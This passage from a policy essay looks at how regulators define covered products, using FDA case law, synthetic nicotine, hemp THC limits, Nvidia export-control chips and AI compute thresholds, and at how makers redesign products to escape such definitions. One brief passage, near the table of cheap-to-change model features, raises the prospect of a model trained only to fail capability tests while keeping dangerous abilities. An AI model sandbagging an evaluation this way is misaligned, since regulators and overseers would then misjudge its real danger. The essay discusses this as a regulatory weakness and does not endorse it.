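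Tobacco companies replied that a product's intended use depends only on what its seller claims for it. The U.S. Supreme Court left that question open in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) and ruled against the FDA, five to four, on other grounds. The Act allows a drug or device on the market only if it is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA had found that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have had to ban cigarettes if the Act covered them. But Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed tobacco would stay on sale. Over the same period, FDA officials repeatedly testified that the agency had no power over cigarettes sold without health claims, and the Court concluded that Congress had ratified that position.

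The FDA tried to avoid a ban by arguing that cigarettes counted as "safe" because prohibition would harm addicted smokers and create a black market. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected this because the Act requires the agency to weigh a product's benefits to its user against the risks to that user, rather than compare two policies. She added that Congress would not have delegated so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion", and ended by quoting an earlier warning against extending the Act beyond the point where Congress meant to stop. Warren had quoted the same warning in the disc case before ruling for the government.

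The two decisions are compatible because covering the disc helped the rest of the Act work, while covering cigarettes would have forced a ban that Congress plainly did not want. Judges interpret a coverage definition together with the duties attached to it, so severe duties give them a reason to narrow it. If an AI law banned any "frontier model" whose developer could not prove it safe, and nobody yet knew how to prove that, a court might doubt that the legislature meant the term broadly.

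### E-cigarettes sold for pleasure

In April 2009 the FDA stopped a shipment of e-cigarettes belonging to Sottera, which traded as NJOY, because they appeared to be unapproved combinations of a drug and a device. Two months later Congress filled the gap left by the tobacco ruling with the Tobacco Control Act, which let the FDA regulate any product "made or derived from tobacco" for human consumption, unless it was already a drug or device.

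NJOY marketed its e-cigarettes for "smoking pleasure" and did not claim that they helped people quit. The D.C. Circuit's *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010) held that this probably put them outside the drug and device rules, and upheld an order that stopped the FDA from using those rules to block imports. The majority read the Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* as applying to every tobacco product sold without therapeutic claims. Judge Merrick Garland thought that decision concerned only products containing tobacco, since NJOY's reading would turn a syringe of nicotine into a tobacco product. He agreed with the result because the 2009 Tobacco Control Act covers products "derived from" tobacco, and the nicotine in NJOY's cartridges came from tobacco plants.

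The same chemical therefore falls under different laws depending on what its seller promises. A nicotine patch sold to help smokers quit is a drug, and its maker must show that it works. An e-cigarette sold for enjoyment is a tobacco product, at least if its nicotine comes from tobacco, a condition some makers later tried to avoid. The trial judge had also considered the advertising. In the extract reproduced in Tobacco Control Laws' *Smoking Everywhere v. Food and Drug Administration*, he said its theme was that e-cigarettes are "fun and exciting".

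### A liquid that met both definitions

Genus Medical Technologies sells Vanilla SilQ, a barium liquid that patients swallow to make their organs show up on X-rays. The FDA accepted that the liquid appeared to be a device but regulated it as a drug. The agency claimed it could apply either set of rules to a product that met both definitions, according to Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Genus put the cost of device clearance at about $60,000 and of drug approval at about $500,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021).

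A device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolised, limits that the D.C. Circuit (2021) called "mode-of-action clauses". The drug definition has no such limits, so on the FDA's reading every device was also a drug and the agency could ignore the clauses at will. The court held that the narrower definition prevails where the two conflict. Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed that the FDA had misread the Act but, according to King & Spalding, thought the majority went too far in the other direction.

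The ruling moved products from one set of rules to another, but the Act still covered them. *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices* (Craven, 2021) reported that the agency began planning those transfers that August. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the FDA also kept some discretion in close cases over whether a product is a device.

### Laboratory tests as a service

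Some medical tests are kits that a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. Others are "laboratory-developed", meaning that one laboratory designs the test and performs it on samples that doctors send in. After 1976 the FDA left most laboratory-developed tests alone. They were then mostly small-scale tests within a single hospital, but large companies now run complex genetic tests for patients across the country.

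In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating laboratory-developed tests as devices. It estimated that the rule would initially affect 79,114 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost the laboratories more than $1 billion a year. On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that he cited the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision on agency power.

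The device definition lists physical objects such as instruments, machines, implants and reagents, so Jordan read the list's closing words, "other similar or related article", as covering only physical objects too. He reasoned that a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform with such objects. He compared it to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is.

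The FDA replied that the chemicals and instruments in a test work together as a "test system", which is physical no matter who assembles it. Jordan thought the agency had invented that term. He also pointed to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), under which another agency oversees laboratories. He argued that this law would have been nearly pointless if the FDA already had power over the tests. The FDA argued that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA concerns how well a laboratory performs a test and the device rules concern whether the test's design is sound.

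The FDA's argument is stronger as policy, since a badly designed test can mislead a doctor however carefully a technician performs it. But the agency's long inaction hurt its case. Jordan found that the FDA had claimed no authority over these tests until 1992, though the agency dated its claim to 1977. The FDA's reading of the law also implied that laboratories had been breaking it for almost 50 years, protected only by the agency's decision not to enforce it. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025.

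The ruling is consistent with the disc decision, because Difco sold a physical product. Together, though, the two decisions may let a company avoid the FDA review required for a test kit by keeping the same chemicals in its own laboratory and selling only the results. Most AI developers also sell access to a model without handing it over, so an AI law modelled on the device definition would need to mention services explicitly.

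### When the maker decides what a product is for

The FDA may infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from the seller's claims. In practice, the seller's claims largely determine it. Peppermint tea sold as a drink is a food, but it becomes a drug if the seller claims on the label that it cures migraines.

This works well against quack remedies. Their sellers have to advertise them as cures to sell any, and that brings them under the Act even if the products have no effect on the body. Senator Royal Copeland, the Act's sponsor, had in mind a machine with an indicator that spun round and stopped at "appendicitis". The definition works badly when customers already know what a product does, such as that nicotine is stimulating or that a chatbot will answer questions about a rash, because the seller doesn't need to advertise it.

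Software makes the problem worse because a developer can change a program's stated purpose without changing its code. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the device definition: hospital administration, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, patient records, the storage and display of test data, and some support for clinical decisions. Decision support must meet four criteria to qualify:

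1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

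The first criterion is the hardest to game because it depends on the data the software uses. The fourth is difficult to apply to language models, which can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how they reached their answer.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, so that software recommending one specific treatment was generally a device, while software offering a list of options might not be. A developer could therefore add a weak second option to keep its software outside the device definition. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This removes the incentive to add a pointless option, but developers must now judge when only one option is clinically appropriate.

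The FDA first judged a feature on Whoop's fitness bands that estimates blood pressure by what it measured, then gave more weight to what the maker said it was for. In July 2025 the agency sent Whoop a warning letter about the feature. Whoop described it as a wellness feature and told users that it was not for medical use. The FDA answered that measuring blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the disclaimer. Whoop disagreed and kept the feature. In January 2026 the agency revised its wellness guidance to allow non-invasive wearables to report such estimates under certain conditions, including that the maker intends them only for wellness.

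Whether a health chatbot counts as a medical device depends even more on how its maker describes it. The exclusion for decision support covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply when a chatbot advises patients. Developers instead say the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, as OpenAI did when it introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. A user who types in her symptoms may still receive a list of likely causes. The FDA could argue that a chatbot's design shows a medical purpose, especially if the developer trained and tested it on diagnostic questions. Courts have not settled whether design is enough to show that purpose without a medical claim, the question the Supreme Court left open in the tobacco case.

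If the FDA leaves medical chatbots alone until millions of people depend on them, it may find them harder to regulate later. In both the tobacco and laboratory cases, judges treated the agency's decades of inaction as evidence that it lacked authority.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, federal courts followed a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, a court had to accept that reading even if it preferred another. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

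*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", but its definition left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department set standards for motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

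Today a court would probably compare the two readings and choose the better one. The department could still argue that its power to set standards implied a power to decide which motors the standards covered, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks that argument would be less likely to succeed than the one based on *Chevron*. The department could therefore lose with a reading that is reasonable but slightly worse than the manufacturers'.

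An agency that had to apply the words "frontier model" would be in a similar position. Suppose Congress covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, but did not authorise an agency to translate that into a compute figure each year. The agency might decide that 10²⁵ FLOP was enough by 2028. A developer whose model was just above that figure could challenge it in court, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's estimate as a reading of the statute. The agency could still persuade the judge, but it might set a higher threshold to avoid lawsuits.

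Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers this somewhat overstated, because the decision still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, point to the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Similar wording in an AI law would let an agency designate frontier models without showing that "frontier" had always meant what the agency now proposes.

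*Loper Bright* also matters less to the cases described here than its fame suggests. The FDA lost over tobacco, e-cigarettes and the barium liquid while *Chevron* was still in force. In the tobacco and barium cases, the judges found the statute clear enough that they owed the agency no deference. But in the e-cigarette case, Garland left open whether the FDA could have won by first issuing a regulation that deserved deference, and *Loper Bright* has largely removed that option.

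### Major questions

The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle, under which courts require "clear congressional authorization" when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, but O'Connor's remark about "cryptic" delegation was an early version of the idea. The laboratories raised the doctrine in 2024, but Jordan found the Act's text clear enough to decide the case without it.

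Supporters say the doctrine leaves the largest decisions to elected legislators. Kagan objected in 2022 that Congress sometimes writes broadly on purpose, because it knows circumstances will change. Her objection applies strongly to AI, because legislators cannot list in advance the developments they want an agency to handle.

Even express authority may not be enough if it is general. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a newly invented kind of AI that needs little compute. Developers could argue that Congress had not clearly authorised the department to use a less objective test to extend licensing to a new and valuable industry.

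Their chances of winning depend partly on what the law requires for covered systems. A duty to send the government a safety report is less likely to count as a major question than a ban on releasing a model without a licence. Congress could reduce the risk by naming the kinds of test the agency may use, including capability tests, and the dangers that justify adding a test. This guidance would also help against a claim that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its lawmaking power, although the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935.

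These two doctrines concern federal agencies, so neither can be used to challenge a threshold that Congress writes into a statute. State courts apply their own rules when a state agency interprets California's or New York's AI law.

### Which way the cases lean

| Decision | Result for the FDA | Other federal law on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic disc (1969) | Won: a drug | Only rules on mislabelled and adulterated devices, if it was a device |
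| Tobacco (2000) | Lost: neither drug nor device | Six tobacco laws, mainly on labelling and advertising |
| E-cigarettes (2010) | Lost: not a drug or device without therapeutic claims | Tobacco Control Act |
| Barium liquid (2021) | Lost: a device, not a drug | The Act's own device rules |
| Laboratory tests (2025) | Lost: a service, not a device | CLIA |

Four of these five cases support the critics of broad wording, including all those since 1969. But the count makes their argument look stronger than it is, because companies sue over the most contestable readings, and the FDA applies the same definitions to thousands of ordinary products without a lawsuit. In every case the agency lost, Congress had also already provided other rules for the product, so the judges were deciding which law applied as much as how broadly to read a phrase.

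The size of the agency's claim also mattered. In the disc case, as in most of the securities cases, the government wanted to cover one kind of product that resembled things the law already covered. With tobacco and laboratory tests, it tried to use an old statute to regulate an established industry that it had left alone for decades. Courts are therefore more likely to accept a broad reading when it closes a gap in a working scheme, and more likely to reject it when it brings in a whole industry or overrides a more specific law.

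An agency enforcing a new federal statute on frontier AI would start in a fairly good position in court, because there would be no long record of officials denying that the statute covered AI developers and no older federal law written for frontier models. The agency could expect to win if it applied the definition early to a distilled model that did much the same things as a covered one. Its case would be weaker if it waited ten years and then used the same definition to license a different kind of AI.

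## Whether makers redesign products to escape a definition: nicotine, hemp and AI chips

A company that dislikes a coverage definition can fight it in court, as tobacco companies and laboratories did, or change its product so that the definition no longer covers it. In the past decade, American makers of e-cigarettes, hemp products and AI chips have all made such changes, and each time the government rewrote the definition.

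### Nicotine made without tobacco

When Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act in 2009, nearly all commercial nicotine came from tobacco leaves, so the phrase at issue in *Sottera*, "made or derived from tobacco", seemed to cover every e-cigarette. But chemists can make nicotine from industrial chemicals instead.

Few sellers had a reason to pay for nicotine made without tobacco until the rules threatened their sales. The FDA brought e-cigarettes under the Act in 2016, and makers had until September 2020 to apply for permission to keep selling them. In July 2020 the agency told the company behind Puff Bar, a brand of fruit-flavoured disposable e-cigarettes, to take its products off the market. Puff Bar stopped its American sales, then returned in February 2021 with similar products that it said contained no nicotine from tobacco. In that year's national survey, about a quarter of the high-school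 students who vaped named Puff Bar as their usual brand, making it the most common choice.

Switching to synthetic nicotine cost makers little and gave buyers the same drug in the same flavours. Synthetic nicotine was several times as expensive as the natural kind, but a disposable e-cigarette made with it held only about 65 milligrams, worth about 33 cents at an assumed price of $5 a gram.

Congress amended the Act in March 2022, 13 months after Puff Bar's return, to cover products "containing nicotine from any source". Makers of synthetic nicotine products had two months to apply for permission, and the FDA received applications for nearly a million products. Many disposables stayed on sale without permission, including Elf Bar, which soon became more popular among teenagers than Puff Bar had been. The new definition plainly covered these products, so getting them off the market required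 enforcement rather than another change in wording.

The amendment still left a gap, because the Act defines nicotine as a single substance with the formula C₁₀H₁₄N₂, together with its salts and complexes. A related chemical, 6-methyl nicotine, has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms, so on a literal reading it is not nicotine, whatever its source. Laboratory studies suggest that it acts on the same receptors at least as strongly as nicotine does. E-cigarettes containing it were on sale in the United States by 2023, under the trade name Metatine. Congress had broadened the part of the definition that makers had just exploited, the source of the nicotine, but had left the molecule fixed. Sellers of "Spice" had used the same kind of gap in the drug schedules.

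### Hemp that intoxicates

Hemp and marijuana are the same species. Congress removed hemp from the drug schedules in December 2018 to let farmers grow it for fibre, grain and CBD, a compound that does not intoxicate. The farm law defined hemp as the cannabis plant and anything made from it, including its "derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers", with no more than 0.3% by dry weight of delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in marijuana.

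This definition fixed one molecule and one ratio, and sellers found ways around both. Some used acid to convert CBD into delta-8 THC, which differs from delta-9 only in the position of a double bond. It is somewhat weaker but still intoxicating, and the law set no limit on it. Others sold flowers rich in THCA, an acid that turns into delta-9 THC when someone lights it. Each gram of THCA yields about 0.877 grams of THC, so a flower with 0.2% delta-9 and 20% THCA met the limit in the shop but delivered

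$$0.2\% + 0.877 \times 20\% \approx 17.7\%$$

when smoked, as much as strong marijuana.

The simplest method was to keep the delta-9 THC and make the product heavier. The 0.3% limit allows very little THC in a dried flower, but it allows 15 milligrams in a five-gram gummy, three times the dose in a common 5-milligram sweet. A 350-gram can of fizzy drink with 10 milligrams of THC contains about 0.003%, a hundredth of the limit.

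The Ninth Circuit considered whether delta-8 was legal in a 2022 trademark dispute. AK Futures, which sold delta-8 vaping products under the brand name Cake, had sued a shop called Boyd Street Distro for selling counterfeits. Boyd Street replied that delta-8 was illegal and that nobody can own a trademark in illegal goods. The court sided with AK Futures because delta-8 made from hemp is a derivative of hemp and the law limits only delta-9. It added that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, it was for Congress "to fix its mistake". A limit set as a percentage of a named molecule leaves a court much less room for interpretation than the open phrase that let judges look past the form of Howey's orange-grove contracts.

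Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025, almost seven years after the original, in the package that ended a government shutdown. *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) sets out the new limits. The 0.3% cap now applies to total THC, including THCA. Each container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects combined. The definition also excludes products containing cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce, or cannabinoids that it can produce but that were made outside it.

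Only part of this is in force. The exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce took effect on 12 November 2026, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026). The rest was due to take effect the same day, but in September Congress postponed it to 11 December. A bill by Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar would raise the concentration cap to 1% and add a minimum age of 21. Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to regulate the products before that deadline. Fourteen Republican senators have urged President Trump to oppose any further delay.

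Congress's new wording should be much harder to design around because it combines a numerical limit with a functional test, and both concern what buyers want from the product. A gummy with 5 milligrams of THC has 12.5 times the 0.4 milligrams allowed per container, and adding sugar or water no longer helps because the limit is an amount, not a percentage. A seller could put 0.4 milligrams in each of many tiny packets, but a customer would have to open 13 of them to get the same dose. Switching to a new molecule won't help either if its effects are similar to THC's.

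The drawback is that the limit covers too much. Reed notes that some CBD oils with only traces of THC will exceed it, though nobody takes them to get high. The delay also allowed an industry to grow that now has a lot to lose. Jonathan Miller of the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, told Reed that the limits would eliminate 95% of hemp cannabinoid products and more than 200,000 jobs. That is a lobbyist's estimate, but few such jobs would have existed in 2019.

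### A chip with a slower link

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell the best of these chips to China. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that reached a set processing score *and* could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

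Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 against a threshold of 4,800 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same processor but a link speed of 400. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the slower link was enough to escape it. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test" and cannot be programmed to exceed the limit. The chip went into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time the rule appeared. Nvidia had reason to hurry, because the first restrictions had put at risk $400 million in expected quarterly sales from China (Fortune, 2023). It also made the H800, a version of the newer H100 that escaped the rule in the same way.

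BIS announced a new rule on 17 October 2023, a year after the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that the agency dropped link speed altogether and added a measure called performance density "to preempt future workarounds". The revised rule uses two figures:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

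$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. This lets officials compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, since a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The rule covers a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

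According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS uses density to stop makers from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, and a buyer could wire four together. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still cover it.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Controlled after October 2023? |
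|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes, with lighter controls |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 | 4,707 | 7.7 | No |

### The H20 and the RTX 4090 D

Nvidia had samples of a replacement within weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the H20 on 9 November 2023, before the new rule had taken effect. The H20 used the same silicon as the H100 with most of the processing capacity disabled, which lowered both TPP and density. The rule also required sellers to notify the government about some chips just below the main thresholds. For a chip of the H20's density, that requirement started at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 2,368.

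Nvidia improved the features that the rule did not count. According to the hardware site Guru3D, the H20's link speed was 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's. In a comparison by Tom's Hardware, the H20's memory could supply 4.0 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

Memory speed matters because a language model has to read its parameters from memory for each token it writes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If a single user is waiting for an answer, memory limits the two chips to about

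$$\frac{4{,}000}{70} \approx 57 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3{,}350}{70} \approx 48$$

tokens per second, so the restricted chip is about a fifth faster. Patel and colleagues likewise found one of the new China chips more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Training depends much more on processing, and there the H20 was up to 6.7 times slower.

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded the TPP limit by 10%, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia disabled about a ninth of its processing cores and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D. A review reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance* found the new card 5.5% slower on average across 16 games. The 4090 D's density of 7.7 would have brought it under the controls if it were a data-centre chip. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown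 University, the density test applies only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". That exemption spares gamers, but it makes coverage depend partly on how a company describes its product.

### Licences in 2025 and 2026

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a "cut line", "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 nevertheless needed no licence until April 2025, 17 months after Nvidia had samples. The government then required a licence for it and for any chip matching its memory speed or link speed, restoring a criterion that BIS had dropped in 2023. Three months later the Trump administration said that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

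In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This time the government set the limits to fit chips that already existed. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of 20,800, just under the limit.

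The January rule also protects against redesign better than any other rule in these cases. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and a company may ship China no more than half as many as it ships to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the A800 or the H20, has no American customers, so the company could ship none to China. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory tests samples before export.

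Even so, China may have received few of the approved chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but they appear in the records as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

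Chinese companies could also avoid the need for a new chip by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged this problem in its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but only asked for comments. It acted on 16 November 2026, with a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days. As with laboratory tests, the original definition covered a physical product but not the same thing sold as a service.

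### Why some redesigns are quick

Makers moved fastest when they could change the defined feature without removing what buyers wanted. Vapers want nicotine and do not care where it came from. People who buy THC drinks do not check what fraction of the can's weight is delta-9. Chinese companies could use the A800 for many jobs almost as they had used the A100. In each case the lawmaker had defined the product by a feature that usually accompanied the risk, and the maker changed that feature while the risk remained.

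Performance density was a better choice because lowering it makes a chip less useful. To get below 5.92, Nvidia had to sell a large, expensive chip that did much less computing. The new hemp limit works the same way, since a product below it cannot intoxicate anyone who uses it normally. Makers can still redesign their products to escape either definition, but the redesigned product is worse for the purpose that worried the government.

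These examples are a biased sample, because people write little about definitions that makers left alone. The makers also had unusually strong incentives to redesign. Puff Bar and Nvidia stood to lose access to a market, which is worth much more than the cost of filing a report. A company facing light duties might not redesign even when it easily could.

### When a weaker chip counts as success

Defenders of the chip rules reply that the H20 shows the 2023 rule working, because Nvidia built a chip the rule allowed rather than evading it. The government wanted China to have less computing power for training, and the H20 supplied much less. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes Raimondo as saying that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, and mentions the H20 as an example.

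For training, the reply is largely right. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia produced about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. Together they perform as many operations per second as about 218,000 H100s. If Chinese companies would otherwise have bought the same number of H100s, the rule cut the processing power they bought by about 85%.

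The reply is much weaker for running trained models, a task at which the H20 matched or beat the H100. Demand reflected this, with sales growing 50% a quarter according to an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*. Running models has also become more important to training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks. A rule that limited processing but ignored memory therefore gave less protection as training methods changed.

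The Council on Foreign Relations cites the weakness of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, as evidence that the export controls are working. Huawei's weakness is better evidence for the separate controls on chip-making machines than for the definition of a covered chip, because the machine controls limit what Huawei can produce however BIS measures an Nvidia chip.

The A800 and H800 did far less to help the government. They kept full processing power, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s that it could still use long after BIS had closed the gap. Synthetic nicotine does not support the reply, because the new product was as addictive as the old one. The test is whether a redesign reduces the danger as well as the regulated number.

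Even TPP has begun to overstate the lead of newer chips, without anyone trying to game it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which its older chips cannot. IFP lists the Blackwell GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. TPP uses whichever gives the higher score, so the GB300 scores 60,000, 3.8 times as much as an H200. At 8 bits, which developers were still using for training when IFP wrote, the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

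### What is cheap to change in a frontier model

A developer can change many features of a model more easily than Nvidia can change a chip, because most of those changes don't require manufacturing.

| Feature | How a developer could change it | What customers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version or stated purpose | Edit the documentation | Nothing |
| Parameter count | Distil the model, or split it into specialised models behind one chat window | Often little |
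| Perplexity | Divide text into longer tokens | Little or nothing |
| Pretraining compute | Pretrain less and use more reinforcement learning | Little, if the model performs as well |
| Total training compute | Find a more efficient method, or accept a weaker model | Nothing in the first case, ability in the second |
| Programming ability | Train the model to be worse at it | Much of what they pay for |

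Parameter count, part of the definition in President Biden's 2023 order, is easy to change, like the A800's link speed, because most customers don't know or care how many parameters a model has. Pretraining compute is a little harder to change, because the developer has to get the same ability some other way. Total training compute is closest to TPP. With a given training method, cutting it makes the model weaker, which is why Heim and Koessler trust it, but a better method can reduce compute without weakening the model.

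Some dangerous abilities are harder to remove from a model than others. Finding security flaws draws on the same skills as writing good software, so a developer could hardly remove that ability without damaging a product that programmers pay for. Knowledge of how to grow pathogens is probably easier to remove, since few customers need it. If the developer removes that knowledge, the law has achieved its aim, as the chip rule partly did with the H20. If the model has only learned to fail the test, the danger remains.

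The January chip rule suggests that lawmakers could discourage such tricks by tying the regulated product to what ordinary customers buy. A law could require a developer to take its test scores from the version it sells, with the same tools and settings. A developer that weakened its model to pass would have to sell the weaker model. This would not help with a model that a company keeps for its own research, because there would be no customers to notice the lost capability.

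## Whether training compute still marks the most capable models

Developers can seldom cut total training compute without weakening the model, so a compute threshold is hard to game, but it can go out of date. Critics object that it covers too many models, because training runs keep getting larger, and that it misses dangerous ones, because developers keep getting the same ability from less compute. Maldonado makes both objections in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules. No single change to the threshold can fix both problems, since raising it would reduce the first and worsen the second.

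### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI has searched for every public model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models, and another 22 might belong on it. Only two of the 33 are estimated to exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still described its training run as the largest known.

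Developers often keep their models' training compute secret. For many models, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. The estimates are good enough for a rough count, but they can't be used to test whether compute still tracks capability, because the method assumes that it does.

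Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

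Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, would not help for long. In the median scenario, models above 10²⁷ appear about a year after those above 10²⁶, and more than 100 models exceed 10²⁷ by 2030.

The projection dates from May 2025 and assumes that training runs keep growing quickly. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶, so the true count may be lower, at least if other leading developers did the same. But Epoch counts a base model and everything its developer later builds on it as one entry, so a law that treated each release separately would cover more.

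The complaint about the number of models is also weaker than it sounds, because regulators supervise companies, and the 235 models would come from far fewer companies. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts most of the small firms that critics worry about from those duties. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so the complaint is stronger there, although developers can try to rebut the presumption.

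### A line that moves with the largest training run

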